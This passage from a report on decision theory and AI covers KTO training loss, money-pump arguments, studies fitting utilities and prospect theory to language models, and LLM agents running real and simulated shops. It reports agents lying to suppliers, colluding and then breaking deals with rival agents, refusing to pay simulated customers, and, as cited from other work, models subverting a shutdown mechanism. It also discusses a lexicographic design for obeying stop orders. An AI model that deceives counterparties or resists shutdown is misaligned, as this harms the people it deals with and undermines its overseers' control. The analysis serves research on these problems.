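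The training loss is the average of λ_y − v(x, y), where λ_y is λ_D for a good reply and λ_U for a bad one. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the loss above zero.

Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights are 1. A reply labelled "good" with r = 3 has a value of σ(0.1) = 0.525, so its loss is 0.475, and training makes the reply more likely. If r reaches 30, the loss falls to 0.057 and the curve is only about a fifth as steep as at the reference point, so the reply has much less influence on further training. A reply with r = 30 and a "bad" label also has much less influence. This limits the damage if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model will be slow to correct a serious mistake.

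In *KTO*'s experiments, the method did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs, although it used only good and bad labels. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended the idea to image generators and cites KTO's resistance to noisy data. *MR-Align* (2025) used it to make reasoning models more factual, and says that handling good and bad labels separately makes the method robust when their numbers are unequal. But *KTO* concludes that no single loss is best for every task.

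### Whether loss aversion helps

*KTO* suggests that training objectives of this kind work partly because they reflect human biases. Loss aversion is the best-known bias, but it probably isn't what makes KTO work. Developers commonly set both weights to 1, so a gain above the reference point adds exactly as much value as an equal loss below it subtracts, and the model isn't loss averse.

A developer can add loss aversion by setting λ_U, the weight on bad replies, to 2.25, as in prospect theory. This is equivalent to collecting more bad examples, because 1,000 bad replies with a weight of 2.25 have the same total influence on training as 2,250 similar replies with a weight of 1. The weights are useful for correcting an unbalanced dataset, regardless of how people feel about losses. If there are 9,000 good replies and 1,000 bad ones, setting λ_U to 9 gives both groups equal influence.

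The psychological interpretation is also doubtful because users never see r. Tversky and Kahneman studied how students valued gains and losses of money, and people reading a chatbot's replies may not value changes in the logarithm of a reply's probability in the same way. KTO also omits prospect theory's probability weighting.

Simpler labels are easier to collect, since a company can gather thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary use but would have to show people two replies to get a comparison. They don't contain more information than comparisons, though. If a user likes two replies but prefers one, labelling both "good" loses that preference. So ease of collection can explain why developers choose KTO, but not why it would beat DPO on equally informative data. The flattening curve is a more plausible explanation for better performance, especially if some labels are wrong.

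An experiment could separate these explanations by splitting each pair into one good and one bad reply, so that every method learns from the same judgements. Comparing KTO with DPO would show whether it helps to treat the replies separately. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line would show whether the flattening matters, and changing λ_U from 1 to 2.25 would show whether loss aversion does.

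## Language models asked to choose between gambles and outcomes

An ordinary language model acquires its way of choosing as a by-product of learning to write text and solve problems. Its developers don't specify a utility function or a loss-aversion coefficient, and unlike Centaur's developers, they don't train it to predict people's choices. Expected utility theory or prospect theory might describe the resulting choices, or neither might. According to one well-known argument, we can know without testing that highly capable systems will maximise expected utility, because a clever trader could take money from any agent that doesn't.

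### Money pumps

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument about AI in 2007. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction for general readers, starts with the question of why an AI should care that a formula is popular with academics. Defenders answer that an AI that ignores the formula will be worse off.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into steps. If an agent's preferences violate one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, so it won't accept such trades. It will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if it maximised expected utility.

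Suppose a purchasing agent manages a company's server contract. It prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $10 to swap a contract for one it prefers. It starts with A. A broker offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $10 each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with its original contract and $30 less.

This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the agent knows that exactly three offers are coming, it can work backwards. It would accept the third, so accepting the second means finishing with A and $30 less. It would rather keep C and be only $10 down, so it refuses the second offer. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents that plan ahead, and Bales accepts that such arguments exist for transitivity, independence and completeness. Nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that violates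 continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however tiny, but that isn't a guaranteed loss.

Bales also doubts that developers will remove every exploitable preference. Company boards survive in competitive markets, although majority voting can give a board cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are transitive. A fraudster can usually do better by lying than by running a money pump, and satisfying the axioms takes computation that an agent could use for something else. Bales concludes that competition may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is likely, but perhaps not very close.

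### Agents that can't rank everything

The argument is weakest for completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the theorems cited for completeness don't establish it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

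An agent may have no preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it can't rank them, and adding a small bonus to one of them distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

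A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent owns the egg and swaps it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It then pays $1 to swap back, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus $1, and ends up a dollar poorer with the egg it started with. But its preferences don't require the second swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus $1 and keeps the album. It never has to act against a preference under this policy, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead.

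*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends completeness by arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. But the agent can pick one arbitrarily, as people do, without being indifferent. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better, even by its own standards, by committing itself to more complete preferences. Suppose the agent has the egg, and the trader offers to swap it for the album, then to swap the album for the egg plus $1. An agent that refuses every swap between things it can't rank keeps the egg and misses the dollar. But the problem is the rule of refusing such swaps, because an agent that looks ahead can make both trades without completing its preferences.

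*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim more precisely, as the claim that every strategy except maximising utility is dominated, and offers a proof that it is false. Bales still suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an AI behaves, not how it decides. I think Thornley has the stronger argument about what exploitation can prove, but the policy shows only that a competent AI system could have preferential gaps, not that real systems will.

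### A utility function for any behaviour

Thornley's agent accepts the egg minus $1 in some situations and refuses it in others, depending on what it gave up earlier. A utility function over whole histories can describe this behaviour, though one over eggs, albums and dollars cannot. But a utility function over histories can describe any behaviour, because we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to all the others. With utilities assigned this way, even the purchasing agent that paid $30 to get its own contract back maximised expected utility.

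*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes this problem, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that even an "agent" that does nothing fits the theory. Knowing only that an AI maximises some utility function over histories therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

Expected utility theory makes predictions only once we limit what counts as an outcome. If the purchasing agent cares only about its final contract and its money, the theory predicts that it won't pay for a series of trades that returns it to the contract it started with. If it also likes changing suppliers, those trades may be worth the money to it. The money-pump argument thus needs an assumption about what the agent values before any series of trades counts as a loss. In reinforcement learning, a Markov reward supplies such a limit. For a language model, researchers have to list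 the outcomes and test whether its choices among them fit a single utility function.

### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question showed a model two descriptions and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each one. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

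They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the formula gives Φ(0.6/0.6), or 84%. The fit is good if the utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them.

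It improved steadily with scale, and more capable models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles like the purchasing agent's. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% we would expect if a coin toss settled each pair. Because the list of outcomes was fixed, this is a real finding, unlike the trivial fit that is possible when outcomes can be whole histories.

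Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility by adding lotteries to the list. Suppose two outcomes have fitted utilities of 1.2 and −0.4. A lottery with an equal chance of each should have a utility of 0.4, so if the model's choices imply 0.7, the error is 0.3. The average error shrank as models became more capable, including for events whose odds the model had to guess, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. For those events, the error correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This shows a trend towards expected utility, but not that the models satisfy the independence axiom, because the Allais choices depend on small distortions close to certainty, which an average over many lotteries can hide.

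Other results fit the theory less well. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. The models' choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better than an exponential one, and more so in larger models. Hyperbolic discounting is a standard finding of behavioural economics, and it leads to the same changes of mind as quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

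The method also can't detect preferential gaps, because a model that can't rank the options must still answer "A" or "B". And if a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent.

### Testing the fitted preferences

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence by gradually improving one option, much as Thornley adds a dollar to the egg. They made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ordered from least to most attractive. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

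On average, the models passed only 59.5% of the time across ladders and comparisons, although they ranked the steps correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. Scores didn't rise reliably with size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning first raised the scores of five of the six models tested with and without it.

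The test is strict, since one slip on any of the six steps fails the whole ladder. If slips were independent, a chance of about 8% at each step would produce the 59.5% pass rate. A model can also pass by being insensitive, choosing the ladder's outcome every time, however good or bad the version. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its choices changed unusually little from step to step. The result casts doubt on how fine-grained the models' utilities are, but it is compatible with a rough and fairly stable ranking of very different outcomes.

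*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found such a ranking when 20 models had to pick between two tasks and then start work on the one they had picked. More capable models again had fewer cycles. Most models chose shorter versions of tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. However, several models strongly favoured the task in one position on the page, a bias the researchers had to remove statistically.

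A preference a model states in a questionnaire might not influence what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked highly or one it ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the incentive preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

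The models could have done better work, since telling them directly that performing well was important produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models didn't ignore the sponsor. An expected utility maximiser might make no extra effort if it doubted that the sponsor existed, and the experiment doesn't rule out such doubt. But if doubt explains the result, the fitted utilities are useless for predicting behaviour in the task.

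Language models also estimate preferences on behalf of users, and these estimates may also be inconsistent. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $200 for one hotel and $150 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $50 to switch from the second to the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested such relationships and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. A travel assistant's hotel recommendation could therefore depend on which question its designer used to learn the traveller's tastes.

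### Gambles, losses and wording

Early tests mainly measured whether models knew the right answers. The 2024 STEER benchmark, for instance, used multiple-choice questions about the elements of economic rationality. Newer studies have models choose between gambles, then fit those choices with the same formulas that psychologists use for people's choices.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, varying the order, the wording and whether the model had to explain its choice. The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises its expected payoff. For leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people, and the highest correlation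 with human choices was 0.42. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between the groups.

The conversational models were also more sensitive to order and wording than people. Their choices changed a lot when they were given a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the odds, while the leading reasoning models' choices changed only moderately.

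The evidence on probability weighting is much weaker. When the odds were stated, the fitted weighting parameter was 0.81 to 0.84 for the leading reasoning models. A value of 1 means no distortion, and lower values mean giving small probabilities too much weight. But if a model nearly always picks the higher expected payoff in three pairs of gambles, many parameter values would fit its choices about equally well. For the human participants, one version of prospect theory gave a parameter of 0.79 and another gave 0.13, although both fitted similarly well.

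Loss aversion is easier to measure. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models sure amounts and even-odds gambles with stakes of up to £12. The loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people. Kimi K2.5's were between 1.07 and 1.28. If nothing else distorted its choices, Kimi K2.5 would risk losing £10 on a coin toss for a possible gain of about £11 to £13, whereas a person with a coefficient of 2.25 would want £22.50.

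Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. Prospect theory still gave the best fit for eight of the nine, partly because most models preferred the sure amount when the expected values were equal. Ordinary risk aversion could explain that preference too.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each result would feel. When a model rated one result at a time, it usually rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the results together, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts of money. These ratings didn't reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts did. A designer who tried to measure a model's "value function" would therefore get a different curve from each method.

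Wording has a much larger effect in models that answer without reasoning first. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used variants of a famous problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain wording, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss wording, the first programme lets 400 people die for certain. Before choosing, a model could sometimes read cards with more information about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

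| Model | No cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

The cards probably helped less than they appear to in the table. Most of their information counted against the gamble, and the models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording. Anything that made the gamble look worse would therefore narrow the gap between the wordings, even if the models were just as sensitive to wording as before.

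Under prospect theory, a framing effect this large is compatible with the weak loss aversion that Marks and Vollberg found. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 106 and the gamble 94, so the theory predicts the safe choice. In the loss version, the certain deaths count as a loss of 195 and the gamble as a loss of 157 before we apply the loss-aversion coefficient, so the gamble is less bad. The coefficient multiplies both numbers, so it can't change which is larger. The preference reverses because of the curve of the value function and the probability weights.

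A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on text about the problem, which appears in many textbooks along with the usual human answers. Chandramouli and Gernand couldn't check whether their scenarios were in the training data. A model may also have learned the theory behind the examples. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes a prompt that summarises prospect theory and tells the model, as a "rational investor", to avoid the mistakes the theory describes. If a model can imitate either the typical person or the rational one in the textbooks, which one it imitates may depend on the prompt. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to reduce the risk of memorisation, although these still resembled the classic ones.

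Models don't always behave as prospect theory predicts on less familiar tasks. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. The models bid too little, and describing the payoffs as losses increased the average shortfall from 2.67 to 3.44, the opposite of what simple loss aversion predicts. Explaining how the payoffs depended on the other bids helped much more than changing the wording from losses to gains.

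On this evidence, expected utility with a nearly straight utility curve describes fairly well, as a first approximation, how recent reasoning models choose between simple gambles with stated odds. Prospect theory describes some effects of wording on models that answer immediately, but its parameters don't transfer reliably from people to models or from one task to another.

### Options that can't be ranked or traded off

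This report has so far treated incomplete preferences and violations of continuity as ways an AI can depart from expected utility theory. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that designers should build both into AI systems. Non-Archimedean utilities, which violate continuity, include lexicographic ones such as the two-part rewards for safe robots.

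One of their settings is a shop's customer-service agent. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a faulty €20 product. An immediate refund would please an honest customer but might break the returns policy. Asking for the product back follows the policy but costs €2 in postage and delays the refund. The shop's manager can't rank the two options. Developers usually force a choice when they collect preferences to train a language model. If they do so here, the manager may pick different options on different days, and the agent could conclude that the manager is irrational. If it instead concludes that the manager is indifferent, it will pick whichever option is a few cents cheaper. An agent that allows for incomparable options can keep both open and ask.

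Suppose the manager orders the agent to stop while it still has 500 claims to process, each worth 3 units of utility. If the penalty for disobeying is 1,000 units, the agent carries on, because the claims are worth 1,500. A larger penalty only raises the number of claims that would make disobedience worthwhile. Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic utility. Its first part, which takes priority, records whether the agent follows the current instruction, and its second part records the value of the work. Stopping scores (1, 0) and carrying on scores (0, 1,500), so the agent stops however many claims remain. When the manager wants it to keep working, carrying on scores 1 in the first part, so the agent works normally.

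Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Strict priority works better for obeying a clear order than for limiting the delivery robot's risk of injuring someone, because the agent either obeys or doesn't, so many actions tie on the first part. But the delivery robot's problem returns if the agent has to consider orders it might miss, since it might spend the whole day checking for messages. If some options are incomparable, the designer also has to give the agent a rule for when to ask and when to pick, and a memory of what it has already turned down.

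## Language models running a small shop

Recent reasoning models choose sensibly between simple gambles when told the odds, but a shopkeeper seldom knows them. A shopkeeper pays for stock before knowing whether it will sell. Suppliers and customers sometimes lie, and nobody can list everything that might happen. Critics of expected utility have tasks like this in mind. Since 2025, several language models have run shops, both real and simulated.

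### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in spring 2025 in which the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shelves. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose what to sell, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers. It could search the web, send messages and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

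Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones, but it lost money. Its worst losses came from metal cubes, which became a craze after an employee jokingly asked for one made of tungsten. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, then bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It also let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

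The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep track of customers and orders, check suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also made it research prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and Claudius expanded to New York and London.

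Claudius also got a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount cost only part of it. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the manager may have done more harm than good, since it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses.

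Anthropic considered the required checks among the most useful changes. But the models, tools and instructions changed over the same period, and staff were getting tired of asking for discounts, so the sales figures don't show how much the checks contributed.

### A simulated year

Newer models have mostly run simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Its score is its bank balance at the end. The model searches for suppliers, orders by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, and honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business.

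Doing nothing isn't safe either, because the machine's location costs $2 a day. At that rate $500 lasts 250 days, and the simulation ends early if the model then misses more than ten daily payments in a row.

The highest average balance by mid-November 2026 was $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about the benchmark. The table combines that item's figures with some from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

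| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

These balances leave out the cost of running the model, which was $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the best model's score.

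The best models keep using their tools steadily all year and buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Some also lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra made more money than either model without doing so.

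Models may behave differently when they detect that a shop is simulated. Slides from an Andon Labs talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason not to pay them. Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand.

In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses listed on its page had lost money, $2,742 in total, and ten had sold nothing. New businesses usually spend before they earn, so it's too early to conclude that these will fail.

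### Why the shops lost money

Some of the failures came from wrong estimates. Claudius didn't have the cost of a metal cube, so it couldn't calculate the profit from selling one. Once it has the cost, refusing a certain loss is the right choice under expected utility theory, prospect theory and causal economics. Showing Claudius the purchase price corrects this mistake, whatever rule it uses to choose.

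Other failures came from wrong beliefs about what an action would do. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, the discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop gains only if sales more than quadruple. A discount for a small group might attract new customers, but this one mostly cut the price for existing customers. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment without knowing who they were. A better causal model would help in both cases, and an expected utility maximiser could use one.

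Claudius also forgot things or made them up. After an employee questioned the discounts, it said it would end them, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At one point it acted as if it were a person and promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. On the podcast Latent Space, the founders of Andon Labs discussed a case in which Claude tried to call the FBI over the $2 daily charge for its machine. An agent has to keep track of who it is and what it has agreed to pay before a formula for weighing outcomes can help it.

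Some of Claudius's generosity may have come from its values rather than from a mistake about facts. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that values pleasing customers can give away a tungsten cube without miscalculating. Opus 5.5's lies show the opposite problem. Under its instructions, only its bank balance would count, and a lie that cuts the price of a soda by 35 cents raises that balance. In both cases, the designer has to change what the agent values but can keep its decision rule.

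Few of the failures clearly resulted from an unwise attitude to risk. Claudius turned down $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, more likely because it never calculated whether the order was worth the risk than because it was too cautious. The customer could have changed their mind after the shop bought the cans. Even if nobody else would have bought them, the order had a positive expected profit as long as the customer was more than 15% likely to pay. Under prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the order would have been worth taking if that chance was above about 27%.

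Fable 5.2 is a better candidate. It ordered in small quantities and so missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. But it also suspected that suppliers were fake and that their bankruptcies were traps. Suppose $100 buys sodas that will sell for $200, and a dishonest supplier keeps the money. If the chance of fraud is f, the expected profit is

200(1 − f) − 100,

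which is negative when f is above 0.5. An agent that dislikes risk and an agent that merely overestimates fraud might both refuse the order. A small first order is also a sensible way to test a supplier, and the mistake is to keep ordering small amounts after the supplier has delivered. As 新智元 reports, Andon Labs thinks fear of risk explains only part of the poor score.

A different decision theory would therefore help very little here. It could help Fable 5.2 if the model's caution came from how it weighed losses or unknown odds, but a theory that increased that caution would make things worse.

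### Ordering without knowing the odds

A shop buys sandwiches for $2 each, sells them for $5, and throws away any left at closing time. On a quiet day 10 people want one, and on a busy day 30 do. The supplier sells the sandwiches in boxes of 10. If the shop orders 20 and the day is quiet, it makes 10 × $5 − 20 × $2 = $10.

| Order | Quiet day | Busy day | Average if 30% of days are busy | Average if 60% are busy | Average if 70% are busy |
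|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 20 | $10 | $60 | $25 | $40 | $45 |
| 30 | −$10 | $90 | $20 | $50 | $60 |

If the owner knows that 60% of days are busy and values every dollar equally, expected utility theory recommends ordering 30. The best order is 30 whenever more than 40% of days are busy, and 10 when fewer are. The shop pays before it sells anything, as in the decisions that Horton thinks the theory mishandles, but the calculation here is straightforward.

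Suppose the shop has just opened, and the owner knows only that between 30% and 70% of days are busy. A cautious owner might work out the lowest expected profit for each order and choose the order for which it is highest. The larger orders do worst when only 30% of days are busy, so the lowest expected profits are $30, $25 and $20. Under this worst-case rule, the owner would order 10.

An expected utility maximiser would instead pick a single probability. If it picked 50%, the middle of the range, it would order 30 and expect $40 a day. But the owner may have no good reason to pick 50% over 35%, and picking 35% would lead to the opposite decision.

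People often treat such ambiguity differently from known odds. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

Suppose the probabilities of the three colours are r, b and y. If a person prefers the bet that is more likely to win, the first choice means r > b. The second means b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both, so Savage's theory can't represent these choices, whatever utility the person attaches to $100.

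An agent that follows the worst-case rule prefers red to black, because red has a chance of exactly 1/3 while black could have no chance at all. It also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because the first has a chance of exactly 2/3 while the second could have a chance as low as 1/3. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler found axioms for a general version of this rule. Their axioms require independence only when the agent mixes its options with a sure outcome.

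It is less clear that people *ought* to choose this way. The statistician Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that anyone who dislikes betting on black can toss a coin to decide between black and yellow. Whatever the urn contains, this bet wins with probability ½b + ½y = ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as betting on red. The coin toss removes the ambiguity, although the person still has to bet on one of the colours afterwards.

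The worst-case rule also prevents the shop from learning about demand. If the shop orders 10 sandwiches, it sells all 10 every day and can't tell from its sales whether 10 or 30 people wanted one. Applying the rule to the whole year doesn't change the order. If only 30% of days are busy all year, any larger order lowers the shop's expected profit, so always ordering 10 still has the best worst case.

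An expected utility maximiser that looks ahead has a reason to experiment. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to 30% of days being busy and a 10% probability to 70% being busy. For a single day, it should order 10. But ordering 30 for ten days costs it only about $60 in expected profit and usually reveals which kind of site it has. If it has the busier kind, it can then make $30 more a day for the other 355 days, so the experiment is worth it.

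Another cautious rule, which minimises the largest possible regret, avoids this drawback. Regret is the gap between an order's expected profit and that of the best order. The largest regret is $30 for ordering 10 (if 70% of days are busy) and $10 for ordering 30 (if 30% are), so the rule selects 30.

The worst-case rule also depends on the range of demand the owner considers possible. If that range includes selling no sandwiches, every order could lose money, so an owner following the rule would order nothing. In Vending-Bench, that policy would eventually end the simulation. The rule makes more sense when a mistake is hard to reverse. An owner with only $60 left might sensibly order 10 sandwiches rather than 30, because one quiet day after the larger order could leave the shop unable to pay the rent.

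### Savage's small worlds

The sandwich example is simple because it leaves out most of what could happen. The supplier always delivers, customers never ask for refunds, and demand has only two levels. Savage thought that his theory applied only to such "small worlds", simplified situations in which the agent can list the relevant possibilities. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who followed the first to its logical extreme would have to choose one plan for their whole life in advance, allowing for every possible state of the world. Savage thought this was ridiculous, since people can't even plan a picnic that way.

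Claudius encountered a possibility it hadn't listed when an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Seymour Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price rose, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it fell, the engineer would pay the shop. Current quotes ranged from $0.50 to $0.80, so at either end of that range one side would owe the other 400 × $0.15 = $60.

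If onion prices were equally likely to rise or fall, the contract was worth nothing on average, and a risk-averse agent or one that followed the worst-case rule would have turned it down. The main problem, though, was that a US law from 1958 specifically bans contracts of this kind. Another employee pointed this out, and Cash cancelled the contract. Even a perfect calculation over possible onion prices would not have revealed the ban.

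Competitors make the list of possibilities longer. In a version of Vending-Bench where several models run machines at the same location, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Savage's states are facts that the agent can't influence, but a rival's price next week may depend on the agent's price today. To keep to his framework, the agent would have to list every way the rival might respond.

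Naudé argues that expected utility theory confines AI systems to small worlds, and so to narrow applications. Naudé suggests that in such applications, worries about AI alignment may become less urgent and might be better described as safety issues. The first claim is true of a system that has to list every outcome before it can act. But AI systems as a whole would not be limited to small worlds, even if expected utility theory were. Claudius could respond to requests that nobody had listed for it, such as one for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, because it had learned from a huge amount of text.

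A system can also build a small world for each decision and leave the rest out. For example, it can use the sandwich calculation to place today's order without deciding what to do if the supplier closes in June. This is a common way to use expected utility, but the theory doesn't specify what the system can safely leave out.

The shop results also count against the suggestion about alignment. Vending-Bench is a narrow task with one clear goal, but several models still lied to suppliers. A purchasing agent that invents quotes is a serious problem for the company using it, even if the behaviour is classed as a safety issue.

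### Simple rules and changing plans

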